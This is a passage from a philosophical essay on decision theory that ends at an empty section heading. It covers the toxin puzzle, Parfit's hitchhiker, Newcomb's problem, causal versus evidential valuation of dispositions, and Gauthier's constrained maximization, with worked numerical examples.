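Michael Bratman agrees with Gauthier that a plan can give a person reason to do something she would otherwise avoid, but he disagrees about the toxin. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) writes that people settle things in advance because they have limited time and attention for reasoning and because they can't coordinate with anyone, including themselves, unless they can predict what they will do. Someone who constantly reopened every question would lose both benefits. But a rational planner also has to suppose that each step will be permissible when its time comes. If the woman expects drinking the toxin to be irrational tomorrow, she can't rationally plan tonight to drink it.

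So we need to know when a person should stick to a plan she no longer likes. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman rejects two common answers, "sophistication" and "resolution". Under sophistication, she should act on her current ranking of the options, whatever she planned. Under resolution, she should carry out a plan that was best when she made it, unless something happens that she didn't foresee. Bratman thinks sophistication is too weak to explain why people should resist temptation, and resolution is too rigid about changes of mind.

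His own test is whether she would regret it afterward. He imagines a pianist who plays in a club every night and has resolved to drink only one glass of wine at dinner beforehand, because a second would spoil the performance. Each evening, after the first glass, the pianist briefly prefers to have the second. By the end of the night he will be sorry if he gave in and glad if he didn't, so he has reason to keep his resolution even while he prefers the second glass. The woman with the toxin, by contrast, will regret drinking it, because she will have suffered a day of pain for nothing when the money was already in the bank. If she doesn't drink it, she will have nothing to regret. Her plan therefore gives her no reason to drink, and since she can work this out tonight, she can't rationally form the plan.

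Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, finds this appeal to future regret a particularly compelling way to resolve the puzzle. It explains why the toxin and temptation cases seem so different, which Gauthier's table of outcomes doesn't. But although she would regret drinking, she would hardly regret the whole course of intending and drinking, which left her $990,000 better off. Gauthier evaluates whole courses and Bratman evaluates the step she still has to take, so the regret test is unlikely to persuade anyone who sides with Gauthier on that point. Neither says she can form the intention at will while believing that drinking would be irrational.

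### A belief that pays and a belief that fits the evidence

Kavka ends by saying that our reasons for action limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe. Hilary Greaves, in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), gives a case in which the useful belief can be compared exactly with the belief the evidence supports. Alice is up for promotion, and her boss is insecure and prefers to promote people who seem to lack confidence. Alice can't fake a lack of confidence, so he sees how confident she really is. She knows that if her confidence that she will get the promotion is x, on a scale from 0 to 1, her chance of getting it is 1 − x.

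Suppose the promotion comes with a raise worth $20,000.

| Alice's confidence (x) | Chance of promotion (1 − x) | Difference between them | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $20,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | $16,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $10,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | $4,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $0 |

Her confidence x produces a chance of 1 − x, so the two match only when x = 0.5. If she is 20 percent confident and notices it, she can infer that her chance is 80 percent, which gives her reason to be more confident.

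The most profitable belief is in the top row, where Alice is certain she won't get a promotion that she is certain to get. That belief is also as inaccurate as a belief can be. Her error can be measured as the squared difference between her confidence, x, and the result, counting promotion as 1 and no promotion as 0. Her expected error is then (1 − x)(1 − x)² + x · x², which simplifies to 1 − 3x + 3x². This equals 1 when x is 0 or 1 and reaches its minimum, 0.25, at x = 0.5. So even if Alice could choose her confidence, she would choose 0.5 if she cared only about accuracy and 0 if she cared only about the raise.

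The $20,000 gives her a reason to want low confidence and to take steps to acquire it, but it doesn't make failure more likely, so it isn't evidence that she will fail. If anything, knowing the formula makes low confidence hard for her to keep. Huttegger describes a similar feedback loop in Newcomb's problem, where an agent's growing expectation that she will take one box is evidence about what is in it, and this evidence can affect her choice. If Alice starts at 0.2 and each time moves a quarter of the way toward the chance she infers, she goes to 0.35, then 0.425, then about 0.46, and ends up close to 0.5. If she moves the whole way each time, she keeps swinging between 0.2 and 0.8.

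Alice could make herself confidently pessimistic only by indirect means, and not all of them would work. A hypnotist could persuade her that she has no chance, but unless he also kept her from thinking about the formula, she would notice her pessimism, remember the boss, and become optimistic. Gauthier similarly says that an agent who makes herself irrational in order to give an assurance has to be irrational "in just the right way".

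### Deciding how to decide

There is a general argument that a person can't really choose a way of thinking, even one she could adopt. Choosing how to think is itself a decision, so she seems to need a further decision about how to make it, and so on without end. Philosophy Talk's *Making Decisions* gives the example of a person who picks the yummiest breakfast cereal because she has already decided that this is how to pick cereals, which raises the question of how she decided that. In practice, everybody stops somewhere. The problem, as Lin puts it in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, is to explain what makes it rational to stop.

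Economists face a version of the same problem when they try to account for the effort of thinking. Weatherson takes his description of it from a 1996 survey by John Conlisk. Let P be the original problem, such as finding the best can of chickpeas. Thinking about P takes effort, so a careful shopper should instead solve F(P), which is P with that effort included. But solving F(P) takes effort too, so perhaps he should solve F(F(P)), and each new problem may be harder than the last. Conlisk suggests that after a few steps the problems become so convoluted that people can safely ignore them. Weatherson isn't satisfied with this, because a convoluted problem can still have serious consequences.

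Weatherson's own answer is that the shopper has to *follow* the procedure that solves F(P), but doesn't have to work out that it is the right one. David grabs the nearest undamaged can because that is what he is disposed to do. If the disposition reliably gives good results for the effort, he is choosing rationally even if he has never proved that it does. Weatherson gives several reasons for this. An engineer designing a machine with limited computing power gives it good rules without also requiring it to derive them. And a finite creature that follows any rules must follow some without consulting another rule first.

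Weatherson defends stopping the process at F(P), rather than at P or further along, by comparing limited computing power with limited information. Nobody has the information to choose what will in fact turn out best, so decision theorists ask for the best choice given what the agent knows. They don't also require her to calculate first how her ignorance affects her knowledge of her own ignorance. If they can stop there when information is limited, they can stop at the same point when computing power is limited.

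Holly Smith's *Deciding How to Decide* (1991) asks whether there is really a regress problem. Her book *Making Morality Work* (2018) distinguishes the principle that makes an act right from the rules that people with limited knowledge can use to decide what to do. Similarly, many consequentialists treat consequentialism as a standard for judging acts and deny that it requires people to decide by applying it, according to PhilArchive's summary of Toby Ord's 2005 dissertation. This distinction makes the regress much less of a problem, because a person can use a good rule without having first decided to use it, and she or anyone else can check later whether it suited someone in her position.

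This won't satisfy someone who is unsure right now which rule to use. Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, shows that under certain conditions the successive levels of uncertainty converge. Suppose the borrower is considering a course that would train her out of her habit, and the course is worth 8 according to one decision theory and 0 according to another. She knows two methods for weighing the theories, which give 5 and 3, and two ways to weigh those methods, which give 4.1 and 3.9. If the gap keeps shrinking, further levels will hardly change the answer and she can stop. But some people's uncertainty may not shrink like this, and they will need one of the other replies.

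These replies show only that choosing a way of thinking doesn't require an infinite series of earlier choices. The borrower can use her current habits of thought, including the one she would like to lose, to decide whether to take the course. The replies don't make a way of thinking available to someone who can't adopt it.

### "Be the kind of person who…"

The most common mistake at this stage is to list "be the kind of person who repays without thinking about it" as an option alongside "repay" and "default". That phrase describes a result without saying how the borrower would reach it. Listed as a third action, it easily beats the other two because it includes getting the loan and has no apparent drawback. People make the same mistake when they tell Kavka's millionaire-to-be to become someone who keeps her resolutions, or tell Alice to be more modest.

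The remedy is to replace the description with an action, and to state when the person would take it, what it would cost and how likely it is to work. Suppose the loan is worth $5,000 to the borrower, the course costs $1,000, and three in ten people who take it stop reconsidering their debts. If the lender would lend to her once she had stopped, the course is worth 0.3 × $5,000 − $1,000 = $500. If only 15 percent succeed, she should expect to lose $250. If the lender is interviewing her tomorrow morning and the course takes six months, it isn't an option for this loan. Listing the option only as "be the kind of person who repays" leaves out the cost, the timing and the chance of failure, so it seems to be worth the full $5,000.

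Arguments can change people too, which makes the mistake harder to spot. Someone who reads Gauthier may become convinced that she should carry out her useful commitments, and she might then win the million. She can decide to read him, but whether he convinces her depends on what she makes of his arguments. If she is reading only for the money, she may notice the weak ones.

Yudkowsky's claim that Rachel could have been someone who takes one box depends just as much on timing. If she had heard about the predictor a year before it scanned her, she could have practiced on smaller versions of the problem or arranged to face a large penalty if she ever took two boxes. Neither step would have brought her the million if she had taken it after the scan.

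## Valuing a way of thinking by its effects and by what it shows

The value of adopting a way of thinking also depends on when the scan happens. Suppose the observer reads someone's reasoning on Tuesday. If she changes how she thinks on Monday, the change can affect what he finds, and causal and evidential theorists can agree about its value. If she makes the same change on Wednesday, it can't affect what he found but may still be good evidence of it, so the theorists can disagree about its value.

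### A driver who reads the traveler tonight

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls the stranded traveler who can't lie convincingly "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. The driver can tell that the traveler would not pay once he was home, so he leaves him in the desert.

In later versions, the traveler's life is at stake. In the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, he is about to die of thirst, and the driver is the psychologist Paul Ekman, who is very good at reading faces and, in this story, perfectly selfish. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* adds that the driver only has to be fairly good at reading faces, if the traveler values the difference in his chance of survival at more than the $1,000 he would have to pay. If he values his life at $1,000,000, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point is worth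 $1,000.

Suppose the traveler can choose between two ways of thinking, "keep my word without recalculating" and "recalculate in town". To put a value on each, we need some assumptions:

- He can adopt either one before the driver reads him, at no cost, and it will last until he is home.
- If he gets home, the first leads him to pay $1,000 and the second leads him to keep it.
- The driver judges him correctly nine times out of ten, whichever he adopts, and rescues him only if she expects him to pay.
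- Rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him, being left behind is worth nothing, and he doesn't care about guilt or his reputation.

The values are then the same as in Greene's model. Keeping his word is worth $899,100 (nine-tenths of $999,000), and recalculating is worth $100,000 (a tenth of $1,000,000).

Causal theorists accept these figures. The driver hasn't looked yet, so what the traveler adopts now will affect what she sees, and 0.9 and 0.1 are the chances of rescue that the two choices would produce. Evidential theorists reach the same figures because each choice is also good evidence of what she will see. Parfit reaches the same conclusion without numbers. He argues that if people should do whatever is best for themselves, they have most reason to give themselves the motives that would be best for them, and it would be irrational for the traveler to stay never self-denying if he could change.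 He applies this to everything a person can change, including hair color.

According to Arbital, an agent who follows causal decision theory dies in the desert because he foresees that he won't pay. This is right if he can choose only between acts and will still be using causal theory when he reaches town. If he can change how he thinks before the driver reads him, causal theory favors the change. But he can't make the change just by deciding to pay, because, as Parfit argues, nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. He needs to become someone who will pay, and most people can't do that in the time it takes the driver to reach them.

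A way of thinking can also have effects that don't depend on any observer. Parfit describes Kate, a writer who cares more about the quality of her books than about anything else. She works until she collapses and is then depressed for a while. She would be happier if she worked a little less hard, but she could do that only by caring much less about her books, and then her work would bore her. A full valuation of "keep my word" would include effects of this kind, which the $899,100 leaves out. One is the money the traveler will lose by keeping promises to people who never read him.

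### A driver who read him yesterday

Now suppose the driver saw the traveler yesterday at a filling station and decided there and then whether she would stop if she ever found him stranded. He doesn't know what she decided, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she will rescue him. He can still choose how to think tonight. By the causal formula, his options are worth

- Keep my word: 0.5 × $999,000 = $499,500
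- Recalculate in town: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

The chance of rescue is the same in both lines because nothing he does tonight can affect what the driver thought yesterday. Keeping his word only adds a 50 percent chance of paying $1,000, which costs him $500 on average. If he thinks the chance of rescue is *s*, keeping his word costs him $1,000 × *s* on average, which is never more than $1,000.

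This cost is tiny compared with what he stands to gain if the driver hasn't made up her mind. Let *t* be the probability that she won't read him until tonight. Adopting "keep my word" gains him $799,100 with probability *t* and loses him $500 otherwise. Even by the causal formula, it is worth adopting when *t* is greater than 500/799,600, or about 1 in 1,600. A causal theorist who follows his own advice will therefore keep his word unless he is practically certain that the reading is over.

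The evidential formula uses the probability of rescue *given* each choice. If tonight's choice is as strong evidence about yesterday's reading as it would be about a reading tonight, these probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.1, and the values still $899,100 and $100,000. This doesn't conflict with his 50 percent estimate, because if he is equally likely to choose either way of thinking, his overall chance of rescue is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

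But treating tonight's choice as equally good evidence assumes a lot, because the driver read the man yesterday and he may have changed since. The table shows what happens as the link between how he was yesterday and what he chooses tonight weakens. These results assume that the driver was right about him nine times out of ten, and that tonight's choice is evidence about her reading only through what it suggests about how he was yesterday.

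| Chance that he thought the same way yesterday | Chance of rescue if he keeps his word | Chance of rescue if he recalculates | Value of keeping his word | Value of recalculating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% | $899,100 | $100,000 |
| 80% | 74% | 26% | $739,260 | $260,000 |
| 60% | 58% | 42% | $579,420 | $420,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | $499,500 | $500,000 |

In the second row, the chance of rescue if he keeps his word is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. In the bottom row, tonight's choice gives him no information about yesterday, so the evidential values match the causal ones. Evidential theory favors keeping his word whenever tonight's choice is a noticeably better guide to yesterday than chance.

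The traveler's memory can also keep his choice from being evidence about how the driver read him. If he clearly remembers spending yesterday planning to cheat anyone who helped him, he already knows what kind of man she saw, and he learns nothing more about her reading by adopting a better way of thinking tonight. His chance of rescue is 10 percent either way, and the evidential values are $99,900 for keeping his word and $100,000 for recalculating. This is the "tickle" argument from Newcomb's problem. It is stronger here because someone who deliberately changes how he thinks usually knows what he is changing from. Under evidential theory, adopting a better way of thinking is therefore worth much more when it reveals how the traveler already thought than when he knows he is changing.

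Changing how one thinks can reveal something that counts against the person who changes. A borrower who takes a course to stop reconsidering her debts improves her chances with a lender who interviews her after she finishes. But if the lender sees her name on the enrollment list before the course begins, he learns only that she has a habit of reconsidering her debts, which counts against her.

### The date of what the observer reads

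In the filling-station case, the driver looks at the traveler and forms her judgment on the same day. When the evidence is older than the judgment, the date of the evidence is what matters to a causal theorist. If the driver reads the traveler's old letters tonight, she learns what he was like when he wrote them, and he can't change the letters by thinking differently this evening.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) works through several such cases with computer programs. In one, someone is about to copy a program that follows causal decision theory, and the program will then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, causal decision theory favors rewriting the program so that it cooperates, because the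 copy will inherit the change and the program will get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, it no longer does, because changing one program won't change the other.

Soares and Fallenstein generalize the result. A causal agent that can rewrite itself at a certain time will prepare for all Newcomb-like problems that begin after that time, but not for those that have already begun. They think this is a serious weakness and illustrate it with a case called Retro Blackmail.

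A researcher has the original code of a wealthy trading program. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He dislikes risk, so he will release the virus only if he is confident that the program will pay. After he gets the code but before he decides, the program can rewrite itself so that it will never pay. Soares and Fallenstein think it should obviously do so. The researcher could then work out from the original code that the program would rewrite itself, and he would not release the virus.

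Causal theory recommends against the rewrite. Although the researcher hasn't made his prediction yet, he will base it on the original code, which the program can no longer affect. If the program is certain that he will release the virus, it expects to lose $150 million by refusing to pay and only $100 million by paying. It would even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that causal theory is the wrong standard for designing such a program. A causal theorist could reply that the rewrite would be useless by then, and that whoever wrote the original code should have dealt with blackmail at that point.

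### Separating the decision from the rule behind it

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) offers a way to draw these cases that makes the disagreement easier to see. In an ordinary causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second. A *mechanised* causal graph adds another node for each variable, representing the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its causes. For a decision, this mechanism is the agent's *decision rule*, such as "take one box" or "pay if rescued", so the decision and the rule have separate nodes.

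In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to her decision, because she acts on the rule. Another arrow runs from the rule to the mechanism that produces the prediction, and a third from that mechanism to the prediction. The agent's winnings depend on the decision and the prediction, but no arrow runs from the decision to the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues argue that an accurate prediction should always depend on the rule and not on the decision. Otherwise, in problems where the agent sees the prediction before choosing, the decision and the prediction would each depend on the other.

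There are two things one can do with a node when calculating expected utility. To *condition* on it is to suppose that one has learned its value, and to update one's beliefs about everything connected with it, including its causes. To *intervene* on it is to suppose that something from outside sets its value. An intervention deletes the arrows that lead into the node, so it can change one's beliefs about the node's effects but not about its causes. With D for the decision, R for the rule, O for whatever the agent has observed and U for utility, the main theories calculate the following:

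- Evidential: E[U | D, O]
- Causal: E[U | do(D), O]
- Functional: E[U | do(R)]

Here E means "expected value of", the vertical bar means "given", and "do" marks an intervention. The evidential theorist conditions on the decision. One-boxing is evidence of a one-boxing rule, which is evidence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing and filled the box. The causal theorist intervenes on the decision, which deletes the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the decision is no longer evidence about the prediction. The functional theorist intervenes on the rule, and both the decision and the prediction follow from it.

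MacDermott and colleagues also describe *updateless* theories, which evaluate the rule without considering what the agent has observed. They define functional theory as updateless causal theory with a broader idea of causation, in which changing the output of a piece of code changes that output everywhere the code runs.

| Theory | Node | Operation | Takes observations into account |
|---|---|---|---|
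| Evidential | Decision | Condition | Yes |
| Causal | Decision | Intervene | Yes |
| Updateless evidential | Rule | Condition | No |
| Updateless causal | Rule | Intervene | No |
| Functional | Rule | Intervene, wherever the same code runs | No |

The last two rows differ when a program plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with identical code. An updateless causal theorist holds that changing one program's rule does not change the twin's rule, and so favors defection. A functional theorist treats both rules as the output of the same code, and so favors cooperation.

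When the traveler chooses a way of thinking, his options are values of the rule node. If the graph has only one such node, his options are worth $899,100 and $100,000 whether he conditions on the node or intervenes on it, because the driver's reading depends on the rule he picks in both cases. But a graph with a single rule node cannot represent a change of mind, because it gives the traveler the same rule when the driver reads him as when he acts.

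To represent yesterday's reading, we can split the rule node into yesterday's rule and tonight's rule. Yesterday's rule has one arrow to the driver's reading and another to tonight's rule, since people tend to keep thinking as they did before. Tonight's rule leads to the decision in town. If the traveler intervenes on tonight's rule, he deletes the arrow from yesterday's, the reading stays as it was, and he gets the causal figures of $499,500 and $500,000. If he conditions on tonight's rule, his choice remains evidence about yesterday's rule and therefore about the reading, and if the link is strong enough, he gets the first pair of figures again. A functional theorist would also get the first pair if he thought that the same procedure produced both rules.

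MacDermott and colleagues explain how people could find the probabilities that each theory needs. For evidential theory, they could watch similar agents and record what happens to them. Suppose they watch 1,000 travelers who keep their word and 1,000 who recalculate, and drivers rescue 900 of the first group and 100 of the second. For causal theory, they need an experiment that assigns each traveler a rule at random, in a way the drivers can't foresee. If they train the travelers before the drivers read them, drivers should again rescue about 900 and 100. If they train them afterward, drivers should rescue about the same number from each group. For functional theory, MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody can yet say how to find the probabilities, even in principle.

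Their figures for a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes show how much the value of a commitment can depend on its timing. The predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. A causal or evidential agent would take both boxes, and so expects about $11,000. If she could bind herself before the prediction to take only the million when it is there, she could expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The last term covers the cases where the million is missing and she takes the thousand. Before the prediction, she should therefore be willing to pay up to about $979,000 to make this commitment. After the prediction, the causal formula gives the same commitment a negative value, because it can't put the million in the box and may cost her $1,000.

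### Gauthier's condition for translucent people

In the driver's case, only he has to judge the other person. In many kinds of cooperation, both sides have to judge each other, and both make mistakes. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier works out when being trustworthy benefits a person in such cases by comparing two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* does whatever is best for herself given what she expects others to do, so she breaks an agreement if she gains by it. A *constrained maximizer* keeps agreements that benefit both sides, provided she expects the other side to keep them too. Gauthier assumes people are translucent, meaning that each can usually, but not always, tell which kind of person the other is.

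Gauthier scales the payoffs so that exploiting a partner who cooperates is worth 1 and being the victim is worth 0. In between, *u″* is the payoff when both cooperate and *u′* is the payoff when neither does, with 1 > *u″* > *u′* > 0. Three probabilities complete the model:

- *r* is the probability that a randomly chosen partner is a constrained maximizer.
- *p* is the probability that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate.
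- *q* is the probability that a constrained maximizer fails to recognize a straightforward one, who does recognize her and exploits her.

Everyone else ends up not cooperating and gets *u′*. This gives the expected payoff for each possible meeting.

| Meeting | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Constrained meets constrained | *u′* + *p*(*u″* − *u′*) |
| Constrained meets straightforward | *u′* − *qu′* |
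| Straightforward meets constrained | *u′* + *q*(1 − *u′*) |
| Straightforward meets straightforward | *u′* |

Weighting each line by the chance of meeting that kind of partner, *r* or 1 − *r*, gives

- Constrained: *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*
- Straightforward: *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

The constrained maximizer does better when the first total is greater than the second. Subtracting *u′* from both, moving the term with (1 − *r*) to the other side and dividing by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition:

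*p/q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)]

The ratio *p/q* measures how well people read each other by comparing successful cooperation with successful exploitation. It has to outweigh the two terms on the right. The first is the gain from exploiting someone divided by the gain from cooperating. The second is the loss from being exploited divided by the gain from cooperating, multiplied by the number of straightforward maximizers per constrained maximizer.

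Suppose *u′* is 1/3, *u″* is 2/3 and half the population is constrained, so *r* is 1/2. The first term is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, and the second is (1/2 × 1/3)/(1/2 × 1/3) = 1, so *p/q* must be greater than 3. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, the ratio is 4, and a constrained maximizer can expect 0.433 and a straightforward one 0.4. If *q* rises to 0.4, the ratio is only 2, and the constrained maximizer can expect 0.4 and the straightforward one 0.467.

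We can judge more easily whether people meet this condition if we know how accurately each must read the other. Suppose each independently reads the other correctly with probability *a*. Two constrained maximizers must both be right to cooperate, so *p* is *a*². An exploiter succeeds only if the victim is wrong and the exploiter is right, so *q* is *a*(1 − *a*), and *p/q* is *a*/(1 − *a*).

| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p/q* must exceed | Accuracy each person needs |
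|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 25% | 5 | 83% |
| 10% | 11 | 92% |

So some combinations of *p* and *q* are impossible. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) examines these limits and also allows for accidental exploitation, which Gauthier's formula leaves out. If only one of two constrained maximizers recognizes the other, she cooperates alone and gets 0, while the other unintentionally exploits her and gets 1. With the payoffs above, counting every case in which only one person cooperates happens not to change the required accuracies.

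The condition also assumes that a person chooses her disposition before other people read it, so that her choice affects whether they trust her. If her partners have already formed an opinion of her and won't revise it, a causal theorist would use the same chance of being trusted in both totals. Straightforward maximization then has the higher total, because exploiting someone who trusts her is worth 1 and cooperating with him is worth only *u″*. Gauthier calls constrained maximization a "parametrically chosen" disposition, meaning that the chooser treats everything except her own behavior as fixed. *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization* (Dean, 1997) defends this description by arguing that a person can choose a policy for dealing with others before she deals with anyone.

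Franssen objects that the argument works only for a single newcomer who joins a population of people who follow simple rules and make no such choice. If everyone else is choosing a disposition too, *r* isn't fixed. If *p/q* is 4 and the payoffs are as before, the condition holds only when *r* is above 1/3. When more than a third of people are constrained, everyone who can choose has reason to join them and *r* rises toward 1, but when fewer are, everyone has reason to choose the other disposition and *r* falls toward 0. A person can therefore use the inequality to choose a disposition only after she has some idea of what the others will choose.

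### Observers who reward the opposite disposition

Dean points out that Gauthier's comparison also assumes that people don't go out of their way to punish known constrained maximizers. The assumption is plausible, but if it is false, a disposition that helps an agent with one observer may harm the agent with another. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, makes this the main objection to becoming a one-boxer in advance.

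Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class were evidential theorists. Many of them would also take one box if both boxes were transparent, when evidential theory recommends taking both. They reasoned that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there. Schwarz accepts this if the agent hears about the problem before the prediction and can *bind* herself, turning her future self into an automaton that is sure to take one box. Nobody disputes that she should bind herself in that case. In his view, she won't be deciding to take one box when the time comes, because she will only be carrying out her plan.

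In the usual version, the agent hears about the problem only after the prediction. Schwarz notes that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks everyone should bind themselves now to taking one box, in case they ever meet Newcomb's predictor. Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in the *original* problem. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it thinks she would take both boxes there, and nothing if it thinks she would take one. In the Revenge, everyone takes both boxes. If the demon is right, a committed one-boxer gets $1,000 and a committed two-boxer gets $1,001,000.

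Suppose that both demons are right 99 percent of the time. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers can expect $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, a difference of $979,000. In the Revenge, someone disposed to take two boxes in the original problem can expect 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, which is $980,000 more than the $11,000 that someone disposed to take one can expect. So an agent expects to gain by binding herself to one box only if she is at least about 0.1 percent more likely to meet the original demon than the vengeful one. Schwarz thinks neither demon is more far-fetched than the other, and that we can't say which disposition is better without more information about the world.

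She can't avoid this by adopting a more refined disposition, such as "one box in the original, two in the Revenge". Everybody already takes two boxes in the Revenge, as Schwarz points out to a commenter who suggests this, and the demon pays according to what she would do in the original. The Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's condition, because its payoff depends on conduct in a different dilemma, but that condition is meant for tests of decision theories. A person who wants to know what a disposition will bring her has to count unfair observers as well as fair ones.

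The better reply, from another commenter, is that people constantly meet others who offer them trust or power based on their character, while vengeful demons are rare. This seems right about most of ordinary life, although there are exceptions. For example, a gang that needs someone to betray an outsider will not recruit a man known for keeping his word. For the traveler, the value of "keep my word" also depends on how often he expects to need a lift. If he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever being stranded with such a driver, the policy gains him only about $799 on average from that source, and he could easily lose more by keeping promises he would otherwise have broken. Schwarz's objection means that the value of binding depends on facts about other people and can't be worked out from Newcomb's problem alone, but it doesn't show that binding is a mistake.

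### Crediting a choice with a reading that is already over

The typical error in these valuations is to count a reading that has already happened as a benefit of a choice made now, without saying which theory permits it. Someone might tell the traveler, after the driver has made up her mind, "Resolve to keep your word, and she will have seen that you are trustworthy." This resembles advice that would have been good the day before. It is false if it means that the resolution will affect her opinion. It may be true if it means that the resolution is evidence of a favorable opinion, but then it gives him a reason only if he accepts evidential decision theory, and only to the extent that he doesn't already know how he was thinking when she saw him.

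MacDermott and colleagues imagine an agent in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem who never committed herself, wishes she had, and decides to act as though she had. The predictor will probably have foreseen this, and she will leave with a million dollars. They state that this reasoning requires her to evaluate her rule instead of her decision and to ignore what she can see in the boxes, so anyone who rejects either step can reject the conclusion.

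Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue for the credit at greater length. A rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions have to cohere over time. If the predictor's success is no accident, it must be picking up signs of the process that will lead to her choice. Her psychology is therefore a common cause of the prediction and the choice. From this they infer a "backtracking" conditional, in which a different choice now implies a different past. If the woman who took one box and won had taken both, she would have been a different sort of person when the predictor interviewed her, and the opaque box would have been empty. They therefore deny the two-boxer's claim that she would have had $1,000 more. (If the predictor had only been lucky so far, they would take both boxes themselves.)

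Viger and colleagues compare her choice to a golfer's follow-through. The ball has already left the club when the follow-through begins, but a golfer who plans to stop her arms at impact will hit the ball badly, because she can't perform the first half of the swing properly without intending the second. They imagine a golfer with a sore shoulder who reasons by dominance. She thinks that whether or not she has hit the ball well, following through can't help the shot and might hurt her. She therefore decides to stop short, and she keeps hitting bad shots.

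This is a good argument for choosing the whole swing in advance, and so for choosing a way of thinking before the observer reads it, but it is less persuasive about what to do afterward. If someone catches the golfer's arms just after the ball has gone, the ball will land where it would have landed anyway. A causal theorist would say that the woman in front of the boxes is in the same position, because departing from the plan the predictor saw wouldn't change what is in the box. If she can't depart from it, she has nothing left to decide. Viger and colleagues would reply that a rational decision can't be separated from the rest of her psychology in this way. The two sides then disagree about which conditionals should guide a choice, and describing the predictor's accuracy in more detail won't settle that.

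A less obvious version of the error is to mix causal and evidential figures in one comparison. The traveler whom the driver read yesterday might value "keep my word" at $899,100, because people who keep their word usually get home, and "recalculate in town" at $500,000, because his chance of rescue is already settled at 50 percent. Each figure is correct under one theory, but the $399,100 difference between them doesn't measure how much better keeping his word is under either theory. Recalculating is $500 better if he uses causal figures for both, while keeping his word is $799,100 better if he uses evidential figures for both, provided that his choice tonight is such good evidence of what the driver saw.

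## Judging an act that comes from a beneficial disposition

Suppose that before the driver read him, the traveler had adopted the disposition to keep his word without recalculating. She saw that he had and drove him home, where she is now waiting for her $1,000. He will never need another lift, and nobody else will ever hear about it if he refuses to pay. He was right to adopt the disposition, but it doesn't obviously follow that he is right to pay.

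Gauthier and Parfit agree about almost everything up to the moment of payment. Gauthier thinks paying is rational because the disposition that leads to it was worth having. Parfit thinks it was rational to become someone who pays, but that paying is still irrational.

### Gauthier's view and his reasons for it

Under what Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory, an act is rational if it has the best expected results for the agent of all the acts open to her. Gauthier instead considers a disposition rational if having it gives her the best expected results, and an act rational if it comes from such a disposition. The traveler loses $1,000 and gains nothing by paying, so paying fails the Self-interest Theory's test but passes Gauthier's.

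Gauthier argues that keeping an agreement can be rational even when honesty isn't in one's interest, whereas many philosophers have tried to show that it always is. In his version of the harvest story, a farmer whose neighbor has just helped him is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, where he will never meet anyone from the district again. If he decides only by what he can still gain, he won't return the help, and a neighbor who foresees this won't help him in the first place.

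An opponent could say that the farmer still does as well as he can, given that he is rational, and that people who are fond of their neighbors or good at lying may do better, just as tall people do better at basketball. Gauthier answers, as he does about the toxin, that being rational doesn't limit what a person can do the way height does. He concludes that if someone weighs her reasons correctly and still does worse by her own aims than she needed to, we have misdescribed her reasons. McClennen (1988) explains in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that Gauthier's cooperator benefits from the opportunities her disposition brings, not from the choices she then makes.

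The opponent may also compare acts with beliefs. A good method of forming beliefs tends to reach the truth, and a false belief doesn't become well founded because it benefits the believer. Perhaps, in the same way, a good method of deliberation tends to find the act with the best results from then on, even if another method would benefit the agent more. Gauthier rejects the comparison because he doesn't think individual acts have their own standard, as beliefs do. The agent wants her life to go well. Her way of deliberating affects how well it goes, both through the acts it leads her to choose and through what it makes possible beforehand, such as giving a sincere assurance. Gauthier counts both effects, and calls an act rational if the most beneficial way of deliberating supports it.

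### The threat-ignorer and the bomb

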